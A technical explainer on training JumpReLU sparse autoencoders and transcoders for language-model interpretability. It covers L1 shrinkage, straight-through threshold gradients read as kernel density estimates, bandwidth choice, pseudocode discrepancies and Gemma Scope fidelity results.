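# JumpReLU thresholds and straight-through L0 estimators, from Gemma Scope to cross-layer transcoders

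## Background: sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the choice of active latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. JumpReLU is one of the functions that an SAE can use to select the dictionary entries for each sum. It gives each entry its own threshold, leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets values below it to zero. Google DeepMind introduced JumpReLU to SAE training in July 2024, and by January 2025 Anthropic was using it with a different penalty. Both companies have also used it in transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate one step of the model's computation. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does in terms of the algorithms it has learned.

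### Residual stream, MLP layers and superposition

A transformer language model splits text into tokens and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer updates that vector twice. Attention heads first add information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on one token at a time, reads the result and adds an output of its own. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified:

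$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{attention}(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It is also the bottleneck between earlier and later layers. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) conjectures that this is why small errors in reconstructing the residual stream can damage a model's predictions, while fairly large errors in a single MLP's output do limited harm.

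The individual coordinates of these vectors are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. If that is right, a good decomposition needs more directions than the vector has coordinates, and it should use only a few of them at a time. Sparsity also makes the problem solvable, because a short vector can determine a longer one only if most of the longer one's entries are zero.

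Exact recovery is still NP-hard, and an SAE finds only what a single pass through an encoder can compute. Bricken and colleagues saw some merit in this limitation, because a stronger algorithm might recover concepts that the model itself cannot access.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and a dictionary of $M$ latents, with $M$ much larger than $n$, an SAE computes

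$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma(\pi(x)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A latent is one unit of the dictionary. Its encoder direction is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and the dot product of that row with $x$, plus a bias, is the latent's pre-activation $\pi_i(x)$. The activation function $\sigma$ turns this into a nonnegative activation $f_i(x)$. The latent's decoder direction $d_i$ is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the decoder directions, each scaled by its latent's activation. Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents, and the Gemma Scope dictionaries have about 16,000 to about a million.

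This report uses "latent" for the learned unit, following Lieberum and colleagues, who wanted to distinguish the unit from any concept it might correspond to. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) prefer "feature" in *Circuit Tracing* because they think it better captures the unit's role in a computation.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

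The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity term $S$, and its coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity.

The natural choice for $S$ is L0, the number of active latents, because anyone explaining an activation has to look at every active latent, whether its strength is 1.8 or 2. But a low L0 is not by itself a sign of quality. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) points out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent and still have no structure worth studying. A fair comparison of methods therefore measures their reconstruction error at the same width and L0.

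Gradient descent cannot use L0 directly. A count stays the same under almost every small change to the weights, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. Early SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, used a ReLU for $\sigma$ (which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged) and L1, the sum of the activations, for $S$. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes L1 as the classical convex relaxation of the L0 problem. L1 pushes every active latent toward zero with constant strength, which is enough to switch off the weak ones.

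Training can lower the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser, because halving all the activations and doubling the length of all the decoder directions halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and L0 unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each decoder direction at length one. A later Anthropic recipe instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

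### Shrinkage

The more serious defect of L1 shows up with a single latent. Suppose its decoder direction has length one and its true strength on some token is 2. If the SAE reports strength $a$, the loss is

$$(2 - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

Setting the derivative, $-2(2 - a) + \lambda$, to zero gives $a = 2 - \lambda/2$, which is 1.8 when $\lambda = 0.4$. The total loss at 1.8 is 0.76 (0.04 from error and 0.72 from the penalty), compared with 0.8 at the true strength of 2. For a general true strength $g$, the optimum is $g - \lambda/2$, and a latent with $g$ below $\lambda/2$ is set to zero.

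On the same example, an L0 penalty instead adds a fixed $\lambda$ to the loss for any positive $a$, so the best value for an active latent is exactly 2. Leaving the latent off gives an error of 4, so keeping it on gives a lower loss as long as $\lambda$ is below 4.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, did a version of this calculation and then looked for the effect in Pythia-70m, a small open model with six layers. The reconstructions from their L1-trained SAEs had, on average, less than 90% of the length of the original activations in every layer but the last. When they retrained the decoder and a scaling factor for each latent without the sparsity penalty, the squared error fell by about 9%. Retraining also reversed about 24% of the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, caused by replacing the activations with their reconstructions.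 They also found that frequently active latents lost more strength than rarely active ones, although the one-latent calculation predicts the same loss for both.

Correcting the strengths after training also leaves much of the harm from L1 in place, which is a good reason to change the training itself. Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the set of active latents, then solved for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs the strengths rose on average, as expected from shrinkage, but the correction closed only part of the gap to an SAE trained without an L1 penalty. A likely reason is that L1 also distorts the encoder and decoder directions during training, which rescaling can't undo.

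### Why a separate threshold helps

ReLU causes errors even without a sparsity penalty, because the encoder bias affects both whether a latent is active and how strong its activation is. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates this with a toy case, to which we can add example numbers. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 2 when its concept is strongly present, 1 when it is weakly present, and between −0.5 and 0.5 when it is absent. ReLU passes every positive value, so the latent is active on many tokens where the concept is absent. Lowering the encoder bias by 0.5 removes these false positives, but it also reduces the 2 to 1.5 and the 1 to 0.5. Scaling the activations up by a third restores the first to 2 but raises the second only to 0.67.

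JumpReLU adds a second number, the threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \cdot H(z - \theta)$$

Here $H$ is the step function, equal to one for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. With $\theta = 0.5$, the noise becomes zero and the values 2 and 1 are unchanged. No threshold can separate signal from noise where they overlap, so some mistakes will remain, but any pre-activation above the threshold keeps its full value. Training has to find a separate $\theta$ for each latent. $\theta$ appears only inside a step function, so its ordinary gradient is zero and training needs a surrogate gradient.

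*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) introduces the Gated SAE, which has one encoder path that determines whether a latent is active and another that estimates its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path. When the two paths share their directions, the encoder is algebraically the same as a JumpReLU encoder.

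Gao and colleagues' TopK SAE drops the sparsity penalty and keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token. This sets L0 directly, but it forces the same number of latents on every token, however much information it carries.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes TopK's requirement of exactly $k$ active latents per token. BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so only the average number per token is fixed. After training, a single threshold $\theta$ shared by all latents replaces the batch-wide selection, which makes the finished SAE a JumpReLU SAE.

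In practice, these methods differ mostly in how the user reaches a desired sparsity. TopK and BatchTopK let the user set it directly, while JumpReLU with a plain L0 penalty requires the user to choose $\lambda$, train, check the resulting L0 and try again. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a 2025 forum post, most practitioners use BatchTopK because it is much easier to train. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) still used BatchTopK for all its SAEs.

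### Transcoders

An SAE describes a state of the model. A transcoder describes a step between states: it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. The equations for encoder and decoder are those of the SAE, but the target changes, and the loss becomes

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs with ReLU and L1. The choice of activation function and penalty is the same one that SAEs face, and JumpReLU fits into a transcoder without any change.

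Transcoders are attractive for circuit analysis, which traces how latents in one layer activate latents in a later one. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, one latent's influence on another has to pass through the MLP's neurons. A typical SAE latent involves a great many of these neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Researchers can measure the influence on a particular prompt, but the result holds only for that prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates some latent after the MLP. A researcher can't tell from the measurement whether the Polish latent always has this effect, or whether a latent for English surnames would have it on another text.

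With a transcoder in place of the MLP, the direct contribution of latent $i$ to the pre-activation of latent $j$ in a later layer, on the same token, is

$$f_i(x)\,\left(d_i \cdot e_j\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of the first latent and $e_j$ the encoder direction of the second. The first factor depends on the prompt. The second depends only on the trained weights, so a researcher can read off the connection without running any text through the model. Routes through attention heads are less tidy, because they depend on where the heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by freezing the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they take on the prompt under study, after which the direct effects of latents on one another's pre-activations are all linear.

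Studies disagree on whether transcoders have lower fidelity than SAEs. On GPT-2 small and two Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity and faithfulness. In a blind rating of 50 random latents of each kind, 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents looked interpretable. On Gemma 2 2B, however, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did at the same L0. They list several possible causes, including Gemma's different type of MLP and an implementation error, but do not settle on one. Readable connections are therefore a stronger argument for using transcoders in circuit work than accuracy is.

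### The sequence from 2024 to 2025

- July 2024: Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind publish the JumpReLU paper, with SAEs for Gemma 2 9B that they train on an L0 penalty directly.
- August 2024: Lieberum and colleagues publish the technical report on Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind had released on 31 July. The release holds more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs that cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model, together with one suite of transcoders.
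- January 2025: Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) give a JumpReLU recipe with a tanh penalty in place of L0. The recipe covers both networks that reconstruct their own input and networks that predict something else. Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results from a lab meeting.
- March 2025: Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic publish their circuit-tracing method. It rests on JumpReLU cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones, for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.
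- December 2025: Google DeepMind (2025) announces Gemma Scope 2. The technical paper, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), *Gemma Scope 2*, bears a September date and covers JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders for all layers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as well as models that span several layers.

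## How a threshold behind a step function can be trained

On almost every token, a tiny change in a JumpReLU threshold leaves the loss unchanged, so the threshold's ordinary gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore looked at the average loss over all tokens, which does change with the threshold. A batch of training data is enough to estimate how it changes.

The step function $H$ that switches latent $i$ on or off in $f_i(x) = \pi_i(x)\,H(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i)$ can also count the active latents, so the loss with an L0 penalty is

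$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} H(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i)$$

The threshold affects both terms, the first through the activations that make up $\hat{x}$ and the second through the count.

### Why the average loss has a slope

If a latent's pre-activation on a token is 0.8, any threshold $\theta$ below 0.8 leaves the latent on at strength 0.8, and any threshold above 0.8 turns it off. As $\theta$ rises from 0 to 1, the loss on this token changes only at 0.8, where it jumps. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is therefore undefined at 0.8 and zero everywhere else. Backpropagation returns a zero gradient for every token, so a larger batch doesn't help.

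Averaging over tokens before differentiating gives a different result. Suppose a latent's pre-activations are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 across tokens. The latent is then active on a fraction $1 - \theta/2$ of tokens, so raising $\theta$ from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers this fraction from 60% to 55%. Each token still has a single jump, but the jumps occur at different values of $\theta$, so the average over tokens changes smoothly.

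The reconstruction error behaves in the same way. To keep the sums short, suppose that this latent is the only one involved, that its decoder direction has length one, and that its pre-activation $z$ is exactly the strength it should report. An active latent then leaves no error and costs $\lambda$, while an inactive one leaves an error of $z^2$. The expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_0^{\theta} z^2\,dz + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{2}\right) = \frac{\theta^3}{6} + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

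and its derivative is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta^2 - \lambda)$. The best threshold is therefore $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.25$ it is 0.5, the strength at which turning the latent off adds exactly as much error as the penalty charges for leaving it on.

### The gradient of the expected loss

In a real SAE other latents contribute to the reconstruction too. Let $r$ be the error that remains on a token when latent $i$ is off. When the latent is on, it subtracts $\pi_i d_i$ from this error, where $d_i$ is its decoder direction. Expanding the square, and using the fact that $H$ is always zero or one, gives the part of the loss that depends on $\theta_i$:

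$$H(\pi_i - \theta_i)\,\left[\pi_i^2\|d_i\|^2 - 2\pi_i\,d_i\cdot r + \lambda\right]$$

The remaining step is to differentiate the expected value of such a product. For any well-behaved quantity $q(x)$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[q(x)\,H(\pi(x) - \theta)\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[q(x)\mid\pi(x) = \theta\right]\,p(\theta)$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the pre-activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove this with the Leibniz rule for integrals whose boundary moves, but the idea is simple. Raising the threshold by a small amount $\delta$ turns the latent off on tokens whose pre-activation lies between $\theta$ and $\theta + \delta$. These tokens make up a share $p(\theta)\,\delta$ of the total, and each of them removes its $q$ from the average.

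With the square bracket as $q$, the result is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[I_i(x)\mid\pi_i(x) = \theta_i\right] - \lambda\right)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x - \hat{x})$$

$I_i$ is the amount by which the squared error rises when a latent exactly at its threshold turns off. The square bracket gives this rise as $2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot r - \theta_i^2\|d_i\|^2$. The shorter form gives the same number if $\hat{x}$ counts a latent at its threshold as half on, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues do by setting $H(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. $I_i$ is large when the remaining error points along the latent's decoder direction. If other latents have already reconstructed the same content, $I_i$ can be small or negative, and when it is negative the reconstruction is better without the latent.

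The expectation is conditional on $\pi_i = \theta_i$, so it covers only tokens where the latent's pre-activation equals its threshold. A token on which the latent is strongly active does not contribute, because a small change in the threshold would leave the latent on.

Turning the latent off also lowers the loss by $\lambda$. If borderline activations reduce the error by more than $\lambda$, the gradient is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold, which lets more of them through. If they reduce it by less, the threshold rises. At the balance point, an additional activation reduces the squared error by $\lambda$ on average, so $\lambda$ is the reduction in squared error needed to justify one more active latent.

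The density $p_i(\theta_i)$ multiplies both sides of this comparison, so it scales the gradient without moving the balance point. If a latent's pre-activations rarely come close to its threshold, the threshold's gradient is near zero, even if the threshold is badly placed.

### Two pseudo-derivatives and a density estimate

A finite batch will almost never contain a token with $\pi_i$ exactly equal to $\theta_i$, so any estimate has to use tokens near the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues build this into backpropagation with straight-through estimators (STEs). An STE leaves the forward computation alone and substitutes a different derivative in the backward pass. Theirs swap the derivatives of the activation $f$ and the step function $H$ for two pseudo-derivatives, with $z$ standing for the pre-activation:

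$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta} \to -\theta\,k(z - \theta), \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta} \to -k(z - \theta), \qquad \text{where } k(u) = \frac{K(u/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

The kernel $K$ is a nonnegative function centred on zero with a total area of one. The paper uses a rectangle, which equals one between $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and zero elsewhere, so both pseudo-derivatives are non-zero only within a window of width $\varepsilon$ (the bandwidth) centred on the threshold.

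The factors $\theta$ and 1 are the heights of the two jumps. When the threshold rises past a pre-activation, the JumpReLU output falls from about $\theta$ to zero and the step function falls from one to zero. The derivative of a jump is an infinitely narrow spike whose area is the jump's height. The pseudo-derivatives spread the same area over the window.

By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss on one token is $-I_i/\theta_i$ times the derivative of JumpReLU, plus $\lambda$ times the derivative of the step function. Putting in the pseudo-derivatives and averaging over a batch of $N$ tokens gives

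$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\left(I_i(x_\alpha) - \lambda\right)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

This has the form of a kernel density estimate, which measures how densely data lie around a value by dividing the share of samples inside a window by the window's width. Here each sample inside the window also carries a weight, $I_i - \lambda$, so the sum estimates the product of the conditional average and the density. The estimate approaches the true gradient of the expected loss as the window narrows, provided the total number of samples grows fast enough that the number inside the window keeps growing too.

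This gives the STE a firmer basis than most surrogate gradients have, at least for the thresholds. Later projects have adopted the interpretation as well as the formulas. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses the same two pseudo-derivatives for SAEs trained on medical text, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes $\varepsilon$ as the bandwidth of a kernel density estimate.

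### A worked example, and the choice of bandwidth

Suppose a latent has $\theta = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the window runs from 0.8 to 1.2. In a batch of ten inputs, three pre-activations fall inside it, at 0.85, 0.93 and 1.1, with $I$ values of 1.2, 1.4 and 0.1. The other seven add nothing to the sum but still count towards $N$.

With $\lambda = 0.5$ the gradient is

$$\frac{(1.2 - 0.5) + (1.4 - 0.5) + (0.1 - 0.5)}{10 \times 0.4} = \frac{1.2}{4} = +0.3$$

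so the threshold falls. With $\lambda = 1.5$ the sum is $-1.8$, the gradient is $-0.45$, and the threshold rises. The two factors of the exact formula are easy to find in these numbers. The average $I$ in the window is 0.9, and the estimated density is $3/(10 \times 0.4) = 0.75$. The gradient is $(0.9 - \lambda) \times 0.75$, which changes sign at $\lambda = 0.9$.

The third value of $I$ is low partly because the latent is on for that input and has removed some of the error along its own direction. At 0.85 and 0.93 the latent is off, so that error remains. If similar numbers of tokens fell on either side of the threshold, the two cases would average to the half-on value in the exact formula. Here two of the three inputs fall below the threshold, so the estimate is too high for this batch.

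Narrowing the window changes the picture:

| Bandwidth ε | λ | Pre-activations in the window | Estimated gradient | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.85, 0.93, 1.1 | +0.30 | falls |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.85, 0.93, 1.1 | −0.45 | rises |
| 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.93 | +0.50 | falls |
| 0.1 | any | none | 0 | does not move |

At $\varepsilon = 0.18$ the estimate depends on one input. If the input with $I = 0.1$ had been the only one in the window instead, the gradient would have been about $-0.22$, with the opposite sign. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the window is empty and the threshold gets no signal from this batch. A small bandwidth therefore makes the gradient noisy.

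A large bandwidth includes more inputs, which makes the estimate less noisy, but some of them are far from the threshold. Suppose that at $\theta = 1$ the window reaches up to 1.8, and pre-activations around 1.8 mostly come from tokens where the latent's concept is clearly present. These tokens provide little information about whether the latent should be on at 1. If their values of $I$ differ systematically from those at the threshold, the estimate will be biased, however many tokens the batch contains.

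Threshold gradients are much noisier in real training runs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens and a bandwidth of 0.001, with activations rescaled so that their mean squared length was one. A latent that is active on one token in a thousand is active about four times in such a batch, and often none of the four will be within 0.0005 of the threshold. When one token is that close, it contributes $(I - \lambda)/(4096 \times 0.001)$, or about a quarter of $I - \lambda$. The threshold of a rare latent therefore gets no gradient on many steps and an isolated contribution on others, and it can settle only because these contributions average out over a long run.

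The paper reports that this bandwidth worked well across models and layers once the activations had a common scale, though its authors suspect that the density estimation literature offers better ways to choose it. A bandwidth has the same units as the pre-activations, so its value means little without their scale. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic-data benchmark, uses a bandwidth of 1.0.

*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports results consistent with slow-moving thresholds. With the original method, L0 hardly fell until about a billion tokens into training, and raising $\lambda$ seemed to have no effect before then. A run needed around two billion tokens in all. Sparse threshold gradients are a plausible cause, but the starting threshold and the learning rate could also contribute.

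Latents that never come near their thresholds are harder to train, because averaging doesn't help when the signal is always zero. Such a latent is also off on every token, so its encoder direction gets no gradient from the reconstruction error either. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related failure in SAEs with thresholds on both sides of zero, trained on SmolLM3-3B. In some runs, after the thresholds began to learn, the loss rose to more than three times its earlier level and stayed there. Among pilot runs at half the full dictionary width, 8 of 16 became unstable with one starting setting and 8 of 8 with another. None of these runs reset the thresholds of dead latents. With resets, all 48 full-length runs at that width remained stable, and no run collapsed at either width. The runs with and without resets also differed in other settings, so the resets may not fully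 explain the improvement.

### Kernel shape

A rectangle is a crude kernel. It gives equal weight to every token inside the window and none to tokens outside it, even those just outside. In ordinary density estimation, smoother kernels usually give somewhat better results.

The choice of kernel made little difference when Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with several common kernels on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using two billion tokens. The curves of reconstruction quality against L0 were nearly the same, and more elaborate kernels brought no obvious benefit. The test covers only one site in one model, but the result makes sense. If most windows contain at most one token, random variation in which tokens land there has a much larger effect than how the kernel weights them. The Kempner Institute's *JumpSAE*, an open-source implementation, still lets users choose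 between rectangular, Gaussian and other kernels.

### The training procedure

Version 3 of the JumpReLU paper contains corrected pseudocode. Tom Conerly and Tom McGrath had found errors in an earlier version. One training step runs as follows:

1. Compute the pre-activations and apply a ReLU to them.
2. Recover each threshold from its stored logarithm, apply JumpReLU and decode the result into a reconstruction.
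3. Add $\lambda$ times the number of active latents to the squared error.
4. In the backward pass through JumpReLU, send the ordinary gradient to the pre-activations and the pseudo-derivative to the threshold.
5. In the backward pass through the step function that counts active latents, send zero to the pre-activations and the pseudo-derivative to the threshold.
6. Average the gradients over the batch and let the optimiser update all parameters.

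The trainable parameter is $\log\theta$, which keeps the threshold $\theta$ positive. By the chain rule, the gradient for $\log\theta$ is $\theta$ times the gradient for $\theta$. Anthropic's later recipe, published in its Transformer Circuits Thread, also stores thresholds as logarithms.

Because of step 5, the L0 penalty directly trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder are trained only to reduce the reconstruction error, given whichever latents the thresholds let through. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compare this to TopK, where the activation function enforces sparsity and the other parameters can likewise be optimized for reconstruction. The penalty gives the encoder no gradient to lower a pre-activation that is just above its threshold. Anthropic's recipe changed this by sending sparsity gradients to the encoder as well.

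The ReLU in step 1 has no effect on the forward pass, since JumpReLU sets negative values to zero anyway. Its stated purpose is to keep negative pre-activations from influencing the gradient when $\theta$ drops below $\varepsilon/2$ and the window extends below zero, but clipping alone doesn't achieve this. With $\theta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, for example, the window runs from −0.1 to 0.3, and the ReLU moves a pre-activation of −3 to 0, which is inside it. Under the printed code, every token with a negative pre-activation then contributes to the threshold's gradient. If the latent would have been of little use on those tokens, each contributes roughly $-\lambda/\varepsilon$ before averaging, which pushes the threshold back up. This may be harmless or even helpful, but excluding negative pre-activations requires an explicit check.

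The printed loss function also differs from the derivation by passing JumpReLU's output to the counting step. The derivation uses pre-activations, and the paper's text describes passing them after the ReLU. In the code, a latent just below its threshold has an activation of zero, so it normally falls outside the window and adds nothing to the penalty's gradient. In the worked example, only the input at 1.1 would then carry the $-\lambda$ term. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the gradient would be $(2.7 - 1.5)/4 = +0.3$ instead of $-0.45$, and the threshold would move the wrong way. When tokens lie evenly on both sides of the threshold, the mismatch roughly halves the effective $\lambda$. A larger coefficient can compensate, but the same $\lambda$ will give different sparsity in two codebases that differ on this line.

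### Earlier uses of the activation function and the estimator

The JumpReLU activation function is about ten years older than JumpReLU SAEs. In *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014) noticed that autoencoders trained on images tend to learn large negative biases. They attributed this to the hidden units both selecting the directions for a reconstruction and setting their strengths. The same defect motivates JumpReLU in SAEs, and their remedy, TRec, is the same function. All hidden units shared one threshold, fixed at 1.0 in most experiments, so the zero gradient for $\theta$ was not a problem. They ignored the jump when training the other weights, and removed the threshold when they used the network on new data.

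*JumpReLU* (Erichson, Yao and Mahoney, 2019) introduced the name for a method of protecting image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that cause wrong predictions. The method replaces the ReLUs in a trained network with JumpReLUs, which suppress small positive signals. Here too the user sets the threshold by hand, using validation data to decide how much accuracy on clean images to trade for robustness. In one test on a network that had already undergone adversarial training, the change raised accuracy under attack from 60.43% to 70.25%, though the attacker knew only the original ReLU network.

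The term "straight-through estimator" goes back to *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013). They credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who proposed treating a hard threshold as the identity function in the backward pass. Bengio and colleagues called the estimator clearly biased, and noted that its sign is right for a single layer of neurons but not guaranteed to be right through several layers. It still had the lowest validation and test errors of the methods they compared in a small experiment on handwritten digits, where 2,000 gating units each had to be active about 10% of the time.

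The term "straight-through estimator" covers different methods. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some authors use it for Hinton's identity trick and others for an estimator derived from a model of randomly firing neurons. The JumpReLU version is closer to the second kind than to the identity trick, which would let tokens at any distance from the threshold affect the threshold. The paper also shows that a surrogate derivative can approximate the true gradient of a network with added noise, and the L0 term is an example of this. Adding uniform noise of width $\varepsilon$, centred on zero, to a pre-activation makes the probability that the latent is active a ramp across the window. The derivative of this ramp with respect to $\theta$ is exactly the rectangular pseudo-derivative. In this reading, a large bandwidth causes bias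 because training optimises a smoothed version of the count.

Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, studied why training with an STE can reduce the loss even though its surrogate gradient is not the gradient of any actual function. They analysed a small network with two trainable layers, binary activations and Gaussian inputs. If the backward pass uses the derivative of a ReLU or a clipped ReLU, the average surrogate gradient correlates positively with the gradient of the expected loss, so small steps against it lower that loss. This guarantee fails if the backward pass uses the derivative of the identity function, and training can become unstable near certain minima. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, poorly chosen substitute derivatives drove networks away from good solutions to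 worse ones.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite this work as related and note that it does not connect the method to kernel density estimation. Yin and colleagues show that a surrogate gradient for the weights points in a broadly useful direction, whereas the JumpReLU derivation shows that a surrogate gradient for the thresholds estimates the gradient itself, with an error that depends on the bandwidth and batch size. The derivation does not show this for gradients sent to the encoder.

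A straight-through estimator can also train two thresholds per latent. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) does this with BiJumpReLU, an activation function it introduces. BiJumpReLU has one learned threshold for positive pre-activations and another for negative ones, and sets only the values between them to zero.

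## The L0 penalty in Gemma Scope and what it achieved

Gemma Scope was the first large-scale use of this training method. Its penalty is linear in L0, so going from 50 to 51 active latents increases the penalty by as much as going from 500 to 501.

### What a linear penalty does

The encoder and decoder are trained only to reconstruct, so the L0 penalty acts only on the thresholds. If changes to the encoder raise a latent's pre-activations, more of them cross the threshold and L0 goes up. The penalty can counter this only by raising the threshold.

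Rajamanoharan and colleagues initialise the thresholds at 0.001 and give the encoder random directions, so roughly half of all latents are active on any token at first. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents that is about 65,000, while a trained SAE typically has an L0 of around 100 or less. The reconstruction error helps reduce the number of active latents, since thousands of overlapping latents overshoot the target. The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ rises from zero to its full value over the first 10,000 steps to avoid too abrupt a start.

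With activations rescaled to a mean squared length of one, SAEs trained with $\lambda = 0.0006$ at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an L0 of about 50. Their L0 penalty was therefore about 0.03, or 3% of the mean squared length. For a latent that overlaps with no other, the break-even strength $\sqrt{\lambda}$ is about 0.024, or roughly a fortieth of a typical activation's length.

Unlike L1, the L0 penalty does not depend on how strongly a latent activates. Each activation also adds the same amount however often its latent fires, so a thousand activations add the same penalty whether they all come from one latent or from a thousand different ones.

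### Fidelity compared with Gated and TopK SAEs

In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs, each with 131,072 latents, on the base version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31. Each run used 8 billion tokens, by which point the training curves had levelled off. They trained each type at several sparsity levels to compare curves of fidelity against L0.

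Their main measure of fidelity was added language-model loss. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token, testing on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently added less loss than Gated SAEs and matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs. The results were similar at all three sites.

The paper presents these results as curves. For a sense of scale, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of the smaller Gemma 2 2B added 0.276 to the loss at an L0 of 20, 0.114 at 80 and 0.009 at 640. A small change in L0 can therefore matter more than the choice between two good methods, especially when L0 is low.

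JumpReLU training was also simpler. It produced few dead latents without the auxiliary loss used for the TopK SAEs or the periodic reinitialisation of dead latents used in the original Gated method. Even with reinitialisation, about 40% of the latents in the original Gated SAEs at layer 20 were dead, meaning that they were active on fewer than one in ten million tokens. JumpReLU SAEs also avoid the partial sort that TopK needs to find the largest pre-activations.

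### Interpretability ratings

The team ran two further studies to check whether better reconstruction made the latents harder to understand. In the first, five human raters judged latents from 81 SAEs, which covered each combination of architecture, layer and site at L0 values close to 20, 75 and 150. Each rater judged one latent from every SAE, which gave 405 ratings. The raters saw examples from the latent's full range of activations and answered yes, maybe or no to whether it was mostly about one thing. The distributions of answers were similar for all three architectures.

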